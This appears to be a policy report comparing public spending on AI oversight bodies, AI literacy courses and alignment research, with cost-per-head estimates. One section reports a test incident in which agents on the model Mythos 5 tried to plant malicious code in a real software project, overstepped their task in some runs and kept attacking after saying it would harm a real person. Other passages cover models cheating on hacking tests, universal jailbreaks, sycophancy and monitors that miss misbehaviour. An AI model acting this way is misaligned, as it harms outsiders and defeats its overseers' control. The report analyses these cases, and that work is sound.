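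The UK's largest recent announcement, TechFirst, is mostly for training specialists. The government launched the £187m digital and AI skills programme in June 2025. Only £24m was for TechYouth, which is meant to reach one million secondary school students over three years. More than half of the total was for undergraduate scholarships, and another large part was for doctoral students. These may be good investments, and a few of the graduates may end up testing models at AISI, but they do little to help the wider public deal with threats such as fake kidnapping calls. Counting all £187m as spending on public AI literacy would overstate that spending roughly eightfold.

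US spending on AI literacy is harder to add up because states and school districts pay for most schooling, and the cost of a lesson on chatbots is not recorded separately. Companies also pay for some teacher training. Johnson (2026) announced in *Expanding free AI training for educators* that Google's charitable arm would give $4m to Digital Promise, an education non-profit, to train teachers and lecturers. The grant equals 40% of the US testing centre's annual allocation. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised $23m to a teachers' union for an academy that aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years, which is less than $60 per teacher.

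Company funding creates a conflict of interest. Google's grant pays for teaching through the Google AI Educator Series, and a firm that sells AI gains when teachers get used to its products. The training can still be useful, but the firm has more reason to teach people how to use a chatbot than when not to use one. The largest pledges are also hard to compare with public budgets. Microsoft's promise of more than $4bn over five years, also from July 2025, includes AI and cloud technology as well as cash, and giving away software costs a company much less than its list price.

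### Why job training counts as literacy

Governments have practical reasons to put job training and protection under one heading. The usual definitions of AI literacy include using AI as a tool, so a course on writing prompts qualifies. Labour and education ministries already have staff, suppliers and budget lines for training, but few have a budget line for teaching people to resist manipulation. The results of job training are also easier to report, because a ministry can count certificates and people in new jobs but not frauds prevented. Higher wages are probably also a more attractive promise to voters than better protection from deception.

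Teaching people to use AI overlaps with teaching them to judge it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day at work may learn where it makes mistakes, but may also come to trust it too much. A comparison of spending on literacy and oversight should therefore account for the share of course hours spent on judging output or resisting deception. If a C$13m programme spends a third of its time on these skills, only about C$4.3m clearly pays for protection.

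### Cost per head

Canada's C$13m divided by its 1.05 million intended students and teachers comes to about C$12.40 each, which is very cheap for a three-hour course. If only 250,000 people finish, the cost rises to C$52 each. The same money also has to cover a stream for the general public, and including those learners would lower the cost per person. Learners also contribute three hours of their time, worth C$51 at C$17 an hour, which is close to the minimum wage in much of Canada. That is about four times the C$12.40 the government pays.

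AISI's £66m a year is a little under £1 for each of the UK's roughly 69 million residents. The table lists the annual amount per resident for the other programmes with a usable spending figure.

| Programme | Money and period | What it mainly covers | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m a year | Testing, research and advice to government | 96p a year |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Up to $10m, fiscal 2026 | Testing, standards and research | 3 cents a year |
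| EU AI Office | About €46.5m at its start in 2024 | Enforcement, and support for AI in science and industry | 10 cents in total |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years from 2024 | Safety research | 24 cents a year |
| Canada's literacy initiative | C$13m, announced 2026 | Courses for students, teachers and the public | 31 cents in total |
| UK TechYouth | £24m over three years, announced 2025 | Digital and AI skills in secondary schools | 12p a year |

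The balance differs a lot by country. The UK spends about eight times as much per year on AISI as on TechYouth, while Canada's literacy initiative costs slightly more than its safety institute does in an average year. Neither ratio is evidence that the government weighed the two against each other when setting their budgets.

These figures don't measure how much harm the money prevents. Suppose that one in 1,000 students on the Canadian course would otherwise lose C$5,000 to a fraud, and that the course prevents a tenth of those losses. It would then save 50 cents per student, far less than it costs. If one in 100 would lose the money and the course prevents half of the losses, it would save C$25 per student, about twice its cost. Whether the course saves more than it costs therefore depends on how common the harm is and how much the course changes people's behaviour. It is not known whether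 AISI's tests lead developers to make safer models. If they do, people far outside the UK benefit too, so AISI's cost per British resident is a poor guide to its cost per person protected.

The return on additional spending is also unknown. Once Amii has written an online course, teaching another student costs almost nothing, but the students who are hardest to reach may need in-person teaching. AISI could run an existing test on another model fairly cheaply, but developing a test for a new kind of danger might take a specialist team months.

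### Compared with what developers spend

Public spending on both oversight and literacy is tiny compared with the cost of building AI. The four oversight bodies together receive about $150m a year at recent exchange rates, assuming the EU's AI Office still gets roughly what it started with. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $91bn of capital spending for 2025, most of it on servers and data centres. That averages a little over $10m an hour, which is about the US testing centre's allocation for a year. Alphabet spent the equivalent of all four bodies' combined annual budgets in less than 15 hours, and the equivalent of Canada's whole literacy initiative, about US$9m, in less than an hour.

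The comparison is rough, because Alphabet's data centres also run its search engine, YouTube and other companies' software, and because it leaves out what developers spend on their own safety teams. Oversight spending also does not necessarily need to grow in proportion to developers' spending. Inspecting a building costs much less than putting it up, and a test that finds a serious flaw is just as useful whether the model cost $100m or $10bn to train. But oversight bodies need some of the same engineers and chips as developers. When developers bid up salaries and chip prices, a fixed public budget buys less testing each year, while the cost of a classroom teacher barely changes.

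## How spending on regulators and testing bodies reduces harm

Money given to an oversight body protects the public only if the body hires experts, obtains access to a model, tests it and reports what it finds, and the developer then fixes the problems. If the developer refuses, somebody needs the legal power to make it comply. No study measures how much harm a pound spent this way averts. The evidence covers individual steps, and most of it comes from the testers and developers.

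Suppose that hiring, access, testing, reporting and repair each succeed four times in five. All five succeed together about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Perfect hiring would raise this to 41%, but the figure would fall to zero if developers stopped granting access. Extra money therefore helps most at the steps most likely to fail, provided that they fail for lack of money.

### Hiring and access

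AISI reported having just over 30 researchers in May 2024. Its technical team has roughly tripled since then and includes former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers can pay such people more than any government can, so AISI advertises other benefits, including priority access to leading models and a structure that lets it work like a startup. A larger budget would help a body hire specialists only if the rules allow it to spend the money on them. Even with more money, the US centre would still face the cap on technical experts that Obernolte tried to remove.

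Money is less useful for getting access to a model. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Ordinary attackers lack this access, so AISI could find some failures that would have been much harder for them to reach. But a developer that dislikes the results can stop cooperating, and AISI cannot prevent this.

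Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download and test them. AISI tested two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their hacking abilities matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Fixing open-weight models is harder than testing them, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

### Testing before release

AISI cannot test everything. In 2024 it said it concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the most capable ones available. It had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). This focus is a sensible use of scarce experts, but it can miss less advanced products that already hurt people, such as voice-cloning software. A partnership with ElevenLabs on voice AI security, announced in February 2026, may partly fill this gap.

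More money can improve a test by paying for more computing power. AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing power an AI agent could use changed the agent's measured abilities. A test run with too little computing power can therefore make a dangerous model look safe. AISI has also released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, which saves computing power for results that are still uncertain.

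More funding cannot easily give testers more time before a launch. AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, and the company released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. More staff could have tried more attacks in those months but could not have postponed either launch. Some problems also have little to do with staffing. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability, so testers have to check how a model reached its answer as well as whether the answer was right.

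### Reporting and repair

The clearest example of a quick repair began in July 2025, when the US centre, then called CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws. Neither seemed usable at first, but the centre combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent to create an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Although the centre had been given early access, it found the flaws in the released product, so users had been exposed for a while.

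AISI's work on biological misuse started earlier. It attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, which led OpenAI to change its products, correct how it enforced its policies, and retrain the filters that detect dangerous requests. AISI was looking for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. By the end, finding one took sophisticated techniques and triggered many alerts, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

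This is good evidence that testing changed something, although OpenAI chose the examples and benefits from looking well inspected. AISI shares OpenAI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. OpenAI's other testing of the same safeguards took more than 5,000 hours and might also have found some of the weaknesses. Nobody ran a comparison without AISI, and the number of attacks the repairs prevented is unknown.

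Repairs to safeguards also become less effective as people find new attacks. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) reports that AISI could still get round the safeguards of every system it had tested. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. A grant for testing therefore makes attacks harder for a limited period, after which the testers need more money.

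People outside government also find weaknesses, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that they often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer. AISI and the NCSC support public reporting schemes but warn that sorting and managing the reports can be expensive and that a scheme does not make a model safer by itself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Spending a fairly small sum on handling reports could help, because a report is of little use until somebody has checked it.

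### An attack during a test

During AISI's July 2026 test, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The episode is evidence for funding testing bodies because AISI learned something important from it, but it is also a reason to be careful about how they spend the money.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents' unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring eventually detected unusual outgoing traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They found no resulting harm, largely because outsiders had been careful. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

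AISI accepts part of the blame. It had given earlier, weaker models open internet access and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models became more capable. It also set up some runs incorrectly, so that the task appeared impossible by permitted means, and did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. But the agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs.

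In AISI's October account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the obvious excuse that the model had taken the maintainer for a fictional character in the exercise. They used simulations without internet access. An agent on a long task works partly from a summary of what it has done so far, so the researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

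After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models the researchers tested, including some from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where the models said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the wording of the question.

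This finding helps to show how models need to be tested, because a tester who had only asked Mythos 5 about right and wrong could easily have passed it. It also matters for monitoring. After an earlier incident of its own, Anthropic concluded that its monitoring would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

However, these results come from simulations, which newer models are better at recognising. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study for that reason. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did not attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected it was being tested. A better score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safer.

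After the incident, AISI began building tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Without this spending, more testing could lead to more attacks on people who never agreed to take part. A funder who counts only tests might still consider it overhead, because it does not increase the number of models tested.

### Bodies that can test and bodies that can fine

AISI and CAISI can test a model and advise its developer, but they cannot demand access, impose a fine or delay a release. The EU's AI Office can do all three for general-purpose models. The state enforcers in the table can fine developers but do not routinely test their models.

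| Body | What it can require | Maximum fine | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Nothing; developers cooperate by agreement | None | Tests and advises |
| CAISSI | Nothing; developers cooperate by agreement | None | Tests and advises |
| EU AI Office | Documents, access for evaluation, and changes to a model or its withdrawal | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Can fine since 2 August 2026 |
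| California's Attorney General | Compliance with duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | $1m per violation | Can fine since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's Attorney General | Compliance with similar duties under the state's RAISE Act | $1m, then $3m for later violations | Powers due to begin on 1 January 2027 |

The European Commission formally imposes the EU fines, but the AI Office does the enforcement work. A developer that refuses to let the office evaluate its model can be fined for the refusal alone, which addresses the main weakness of voluntary testing. However, the power is new, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

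Whether more investigators would deter violations depends on the size of the fine. Suppose a developer can save $5m by ignoring a duty. If the only penalty is a single $1m fine, the developer comes out $4m ahead even if it is certain to be caught, so more investigators would not deter it. The maximum EU fine for a developer with a turnover of $20bn is $600m. Even a 1% chance of paying that costs the developer $6m on average, which is more than it saves, and more investigators would raise that chance. In practice, regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a developer in California might face several fines as well as bad publicity.

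The US has no comparable federal law. A bill called the FRONTIER Act was still before Congress in August 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But the government has already shown that it can take a model off the market without such a law.

Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood the problem to be a narrow method of bypassing Fable's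 safeguards, which had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

The US government and AISI had both helped test those safeguards in the weeks before the launch. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a finding by researchers at Amazon led to the order. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. Some users then complained that the model refused more harmless coding and biology questions than before.

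Within three weeks, the order got a response that no voluntary tester could have compelled. It also cut off a product that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people, and there was no published standard for other developers to follow. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The company has an obvious interest in taking this position, but a developer can hardly design a model to meet a requirement it has not seen.

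### The US testing centre in 2026

The US centre lost two directors in three months. In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead it, but he was gone within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the Commerce Department's account that it picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (Slashdot, 2026), quoting the Washington Post, cites unnamed sources who say that he started on a Monday and that the White House forced him out that Thursday because he had worked at Anthropic. The company had been in a bitter dispute with the administration.

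His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In early November the centre still had no permanent head. Arvind Raman, who runs its parent agency, NIST, was filling in.

The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In late July AISI still listed an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 conducted jointly with the centre, but by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. Private test results can still help a developer, but the public, other developers and Congress cannot learn from them, and outsiders cannot check whether the centre is doing its job.

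In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

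Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, or alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, since a small body that cannot impose fines needs somebody powerful to take its findings seriously. But prominence helps the public only if the centre can still report bad news, and it has published less as it has moved closer to the White House.

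### Regulatory capture and dependence on one institution

Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Even without bribery, a testing body may become reluctant to criticise developers if it hires from them, relies on them for access and hopes to keep their goodwill. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. This may be because the company finds the tests useful, prefers a tester without legal powers to a regulator with them, or both.

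Political control is a separate danger, though it can lead to capture if the politicians in charge favour the industry. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration later took Anthropic's newest models offline, so it has not simply favoured developers. A White House in a dispute with one developer could press a testing body to be harsh on that company and lenient with its competitors, so developers also have reasons to want an independent tester.

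*Fable's Return and Fallout* raises a related worry that government control over releases could let through only a few companies' models. Large developers can afford lawyers and months of testing, while small ones may not. The article has its own connection to the industry, since DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board, but any system that requires approval before release carries this risk.

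A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would do more for the US centre's independence than a bigger budget, and both would cost little. More money would have let the centre run more tests in 2026, but it would not have kept Burns in his job or made anyone publish the results. The bill to establish the centre in law might make it harder to abolish, but it would not resolve the critics' concerns unless it also protected the director and the reports.

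Spreading money across several bodies reduces the damage when one of them fails. If two bodies each had a one-in-five chance of failing in a given year, for unrelated reasons, both would fail in the same year only about once every 25 years. Different testers also find different things, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5 after two governments had helped to test it. But several bodies compete for the same few experts and repeat some of each other's work. They also share some risks, since a developer can refuse access to both AISI and CAISSI.

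A foundation can also pay for testers outside government. AISI is sharing records of the July incident with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, so METR can review what happened. No president or minister can dismiss METR's director, but METR depends on AISI and the developers for the records it needs.

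## What money for alignment research buys

A test can show that a model will attack a stranger's software project, as AISI's did in July 2026. Alignment research tries to work out how to train a model that won't. Without that research, a regulator who orders a developer to withdraw a dangerous model can't tell the developer how to build a safe one.

A method that works protects everyone who uses the model without requiring them to learn or do anything. It can also protect people who never use it, such as the maintainer who received the malicious code. But it protects nobody until a developer adopts it. The EU's AI Office can order a change to a model, while a researcher with a grant can usually only publish a method and hope developers use it.

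### One fault, fixed for everyone

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistake. For example, a user who writes that antibiotics cure flu and asks for the right dose may get a dose instead of a correction. Training is part of the cause. Developers commonly reward a model for giving the kind of answers that human raters prefer, and people often prefer answers that agree with them.

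*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google, tested a way to make models less likely to agree with users who are wrong. The models rejected obviously wrong sums when nobody had expressed an opinion, but often accepted them when the user claimed to believe them. After a short round of extra training on examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true, the larger models mostly stopped agreeing with the user about the sums. The examples were cheap to produce because software could generate them from existing datasets.

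The same fault appeared in ChatGPT after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, its main model at the time, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept sycophancy in check. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, who got the older version back without having to learn anything about AI, though the faulty update had also reached all of them within days.

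Researchers have tried teaching users to notice sycophancy, but lessons have to reach each person separately. At the C$12.40 per learner that Canada is paying for its AI course, teaching 500 million people would cost C$6.2bn, and they would still have to remember the lesson when a chatbot praised their plan. One advantage of teaching is that people who learn to distrust easy agreement can do so with any chatbot, including an open-weight model that a stranger has altered, while a change to how models are trained affects only the models whose developers adopt it. If done badly, such a change can also produce a model that contradicts people who are right.

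### Who pays now

AISI launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme for alignment research, in July 2025 with just over £15m. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners have since raised the total to £27m. The partners include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several charities, and the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6m, about a fifth of the total, so the £27m overstates what taxpayers are spending. It is also a one-off sum, whereas AISI's £66m budget is annual.

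The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received a grant for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. In another project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, a process close to what causes sycophancy.

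In February 2026 the government promised a second round of AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The programme's page now says a similar programme is "unlikely" in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

Philanthropists spend far more. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and is on track for more than $1bn in 2026. It committed $352m in August 2026 alone.

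The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, also covers smaller funders. Its estimates add up to about $550m for 2025 and $1.8bn for 2026. They include $250m expected this year from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. These totals are rough because many entries are guesses and some money may be counted twice. They also cover much more than alignment research. Coefficient Giving's grants, for example, include $68m over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI.

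Developers publish little about their own spending. The best figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work, as the company defined it, used about 6% of its AI research and development computing power in the week from 13 to 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10bn in the third quarter of 2026. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that serving paying customers accounts for at most 27–38% of the company's compute spending. If two-thirds of the $10bn went to research and 6% of that to safety, Anthropic would be spending about $400m a quarter on computing power for safety, roughly eleven times the whole Alignment Project.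 The true figure may well be lower, because some of the computing power not used to serve customers probably has internal uses other than research.

### Why a government might pay

A published training method is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can easily keep others from using it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes other companies' ability to adopt published safety methods as part of Anthropic's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

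A developer that pays for alignment research gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a method costs $20m to develop and would prevent $100m of harm, but would bring its developer only $10m in extra sales and avoided lawsuits. The developer would lose $10m by doing the research, although society as a whole would gain $80m. The developer might earn more by keeping the method secret, but then users of other models would get no protection. A public funder can require grant recipients to publish their methods.

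Developers have good reasons to pay for reliability, since customers want a model that follows instructions. They have less reason to fix faults that customers like. For example, OpenAI's use of user ratings as a reward signal helped make the updated GPT-4o more sycophantic. Competition can make this worse. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders told Axios the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Amodei also argues that competition can favour safety, because recruits choose companies with responsible practices and rivals then copy them. This may work for practices that recruits can see and care about, but it is less likely to help with a subtle fault that only shows up over thousands of conversations.

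This is an argument for someone other than developers to pay, and philanthropists already do. But much of their money depends on the value of AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40bn a year to American giving for all causes. His projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*), and Anthropic has since listed.

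Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how exposed safety funding is to a crash in these companies' value. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate of a 10% chance of a drastic fall, such as 80%, within two years, but would have guessed a higher chance. Another suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding could be less valuable afterwards. Preparing for much more powerful AI would be less valuable then, but hundreds of millions of people would still be using the existing models, which would still have faults. Public funding would be useful in that situation, provided the government didn't cut it at the same time.

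### Would developers do the work anyway?

A grant adds nothing if it pays for work that a developer would have done and published anyway. Developers publish serious safety research, even when the results are unwelcome. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined whether people will still be able to supervise models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

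The researchers couldn't measure this directly, so they instead measured how well a model can reason without writing anything down and how well it can control what its written reasoning shows. Better basic training and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and training on text produced by other models could both increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The study needed access to how a developer builds its models, so an academic group would have struggled to do it.

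But a developer can drop alignment research when its priorities change. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning AI systems much more capable than people. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. Spending more on safety doesn't necessarily fund more research either. The overhead described in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) is substantial, but it comes from monitoring models rather than learning how to align them.

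Public funders can reduce the overlap with developers' research by choosing work that developers are unlikely to do, such as theory with no foreseeable product, checks on developers' findings, and research on model faults that users enjoy. They could also ask applicants which developer might otherwise fund the work. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project makes the overlap harder to judge from outside, because the company might have spent the £5.6m on its own researchers.

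### Scarce people and scarce chips

Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff time is the main limit on its impact. If the supply of skilled researchers is fixed, more money mostly raises their pay or moves them between employers. Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist when it launched the Alignment Project. He now leads Resolution, a new alignment organisation for which Coefficient Giving approved a $160m grant, more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding. Irving may achieve more there than he would have at AISI, but only the difference is a gain from the move.

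The supply isn't completely fixed, however. Coefficient Giving has approved $10m to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The Alignment Project's 800 applications also suggest that many researchers would do alignment work if someone paid them, although AISI shortlisted only about one in eight. New researchers need time to become useful, so a steady programme announced years ahead will probably attract more of them than a large sum that has to be spent quickly.

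Computing power is a harder constraint. When the UK government launched the project, it announced grants of up to £1m and cloud computing credits of up to £5m. Anthropic spends the equivalent of £5m on computing in about an hour and a half. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer, offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits for safety work on open-weight models (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026, *Announcing Safety Research Grants*). These sums can pay for useful experiments on small models, and much theoretical work needs little computing power. But testing whether a method still works on the largest models usually requires a developer's cooperation.

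### Safety research that speeds up AI

Some alignment research also makes AI more capable. One of AISI's 60 projects, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, aims to make the results of training easier to predict, so that developers can steer models towards safer behaviour. It will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, developers may adopt the change for its speed, whether or not it makes models safer.

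This is a reason to choose projects carefully rather than to stop funding the field. Developers spend billions on capability, so a grant of a few hundred thousand pounds will rarely speed them up much, but it can make a large difference in a neglected area of safety. Developers also adopt safety methods more readily when those methods improve performance. The projects to avoid are those that would mainly speed up training and whose safety benefit depends on several further steps.

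### Nobody knows the return

If each of the 60 projects has a 2% chance of producing a method that developers adopt widely, and the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is 70% (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). If each project's chance is only 0.2%, the figure falls to 11%. Both estimates are plausible, and AISI's published results don't yet show which is closer.

Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. But Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group thinks this would take many years of slower development. The group doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align AI systems far more capable than people, even with AI speeding up the research.

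Gan uses the same group's forecasts to model how a developer should divide its computing power. In the main scenario, people have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI if development continues at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts the chance to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. These returns would be very large, but Gan set the productivity of safety research to match one of the group's judgements, so the result shows what those judgements imply and isn't evidence that they are right. The model also assumes that doubling safety's share of computing power from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, so the next dollar buys much less than the average one.

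Some spending is still justified despite uncertainty this large, because the possible benefit is also large and more modest results can still help. A fix for sycophancy is worth having even if nobody works out how to control far more capable systems. The uncertainty does favour many varied grants over one large one, with more money for the projects that show results.

Gan's main scenario also assumes that safety knowledge keeps its value as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. This makes research on new ways to supervise models more valuable, but it also means that a method may stop working after a few model generations and funders may have to pay to replace it.

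## What experiments on AI literacy have found

Researchers can test a lesson on AI in an afternoon, while the results of an alignment grant may take years to appear. They give the lesson to some people, give others a different lesson or none, and compare how the two groups behave. Most of these trials are small and date from 2025 or 2026. They show that short lessons and warnings can change how people treat a chatbot. It is less clear whether they improve people's decisions, because some lessons lead people to reject good advice along with bad.

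### Resisting persuasion

The largest trial, Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), tested a four-sentence warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on a political topic before and after talking to a chatbot instructed to change it. Before the conversation, some participants, chosen at random, read the warning that chatbots can make honest mistakes, that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 topics with Grok 4.5.

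The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48.1%, or only about 2 points on the 100-point scale that participants used. The 95% confidence interval for the percentage reduction, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, was 36.8% to 59.5%.

The percentage sounds more impressive than the 2 points because the chatbots hadn't moved people very far to begin with. Without a warning, attitudes shifted by an average of 8.4 points towards the chatbot's side. Two points is about a quarter of 8.4 rather than half because Orchinik and Rand calculated a separate percentage for each topic or style of argument and then averaged those, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The 8.4 points is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. Some of it may not be persuasion, because the chatbots mostly argued against a person's starting view, and people who give an extreme answer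 once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway.

The reduction in points better shows how much the warning achieves today, but the percentage reduction matters more for predicting how it would work against a more persuasive chatbot. If a future chatbot moved people by 20 points, a warning that always halves the effect would reduce it by 10 points, while one that always removes 2 points would hardly help. Orchinik and Rand found no sign that the percentage varied between topics, which slightly favours the view that the warning removes a constant share of the effect, but they didn't test stronger chatbots.

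General trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance, so the warning doesn't seem to have worked by making people distrust AI in general. Some participants in the Grok experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this worked no better than the general warning. The general warning is also more practical, because whoever displays it will seldom know a chatbot's hidden instructions. However, Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning also makes people resist accurate arguments, such as those used to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory.

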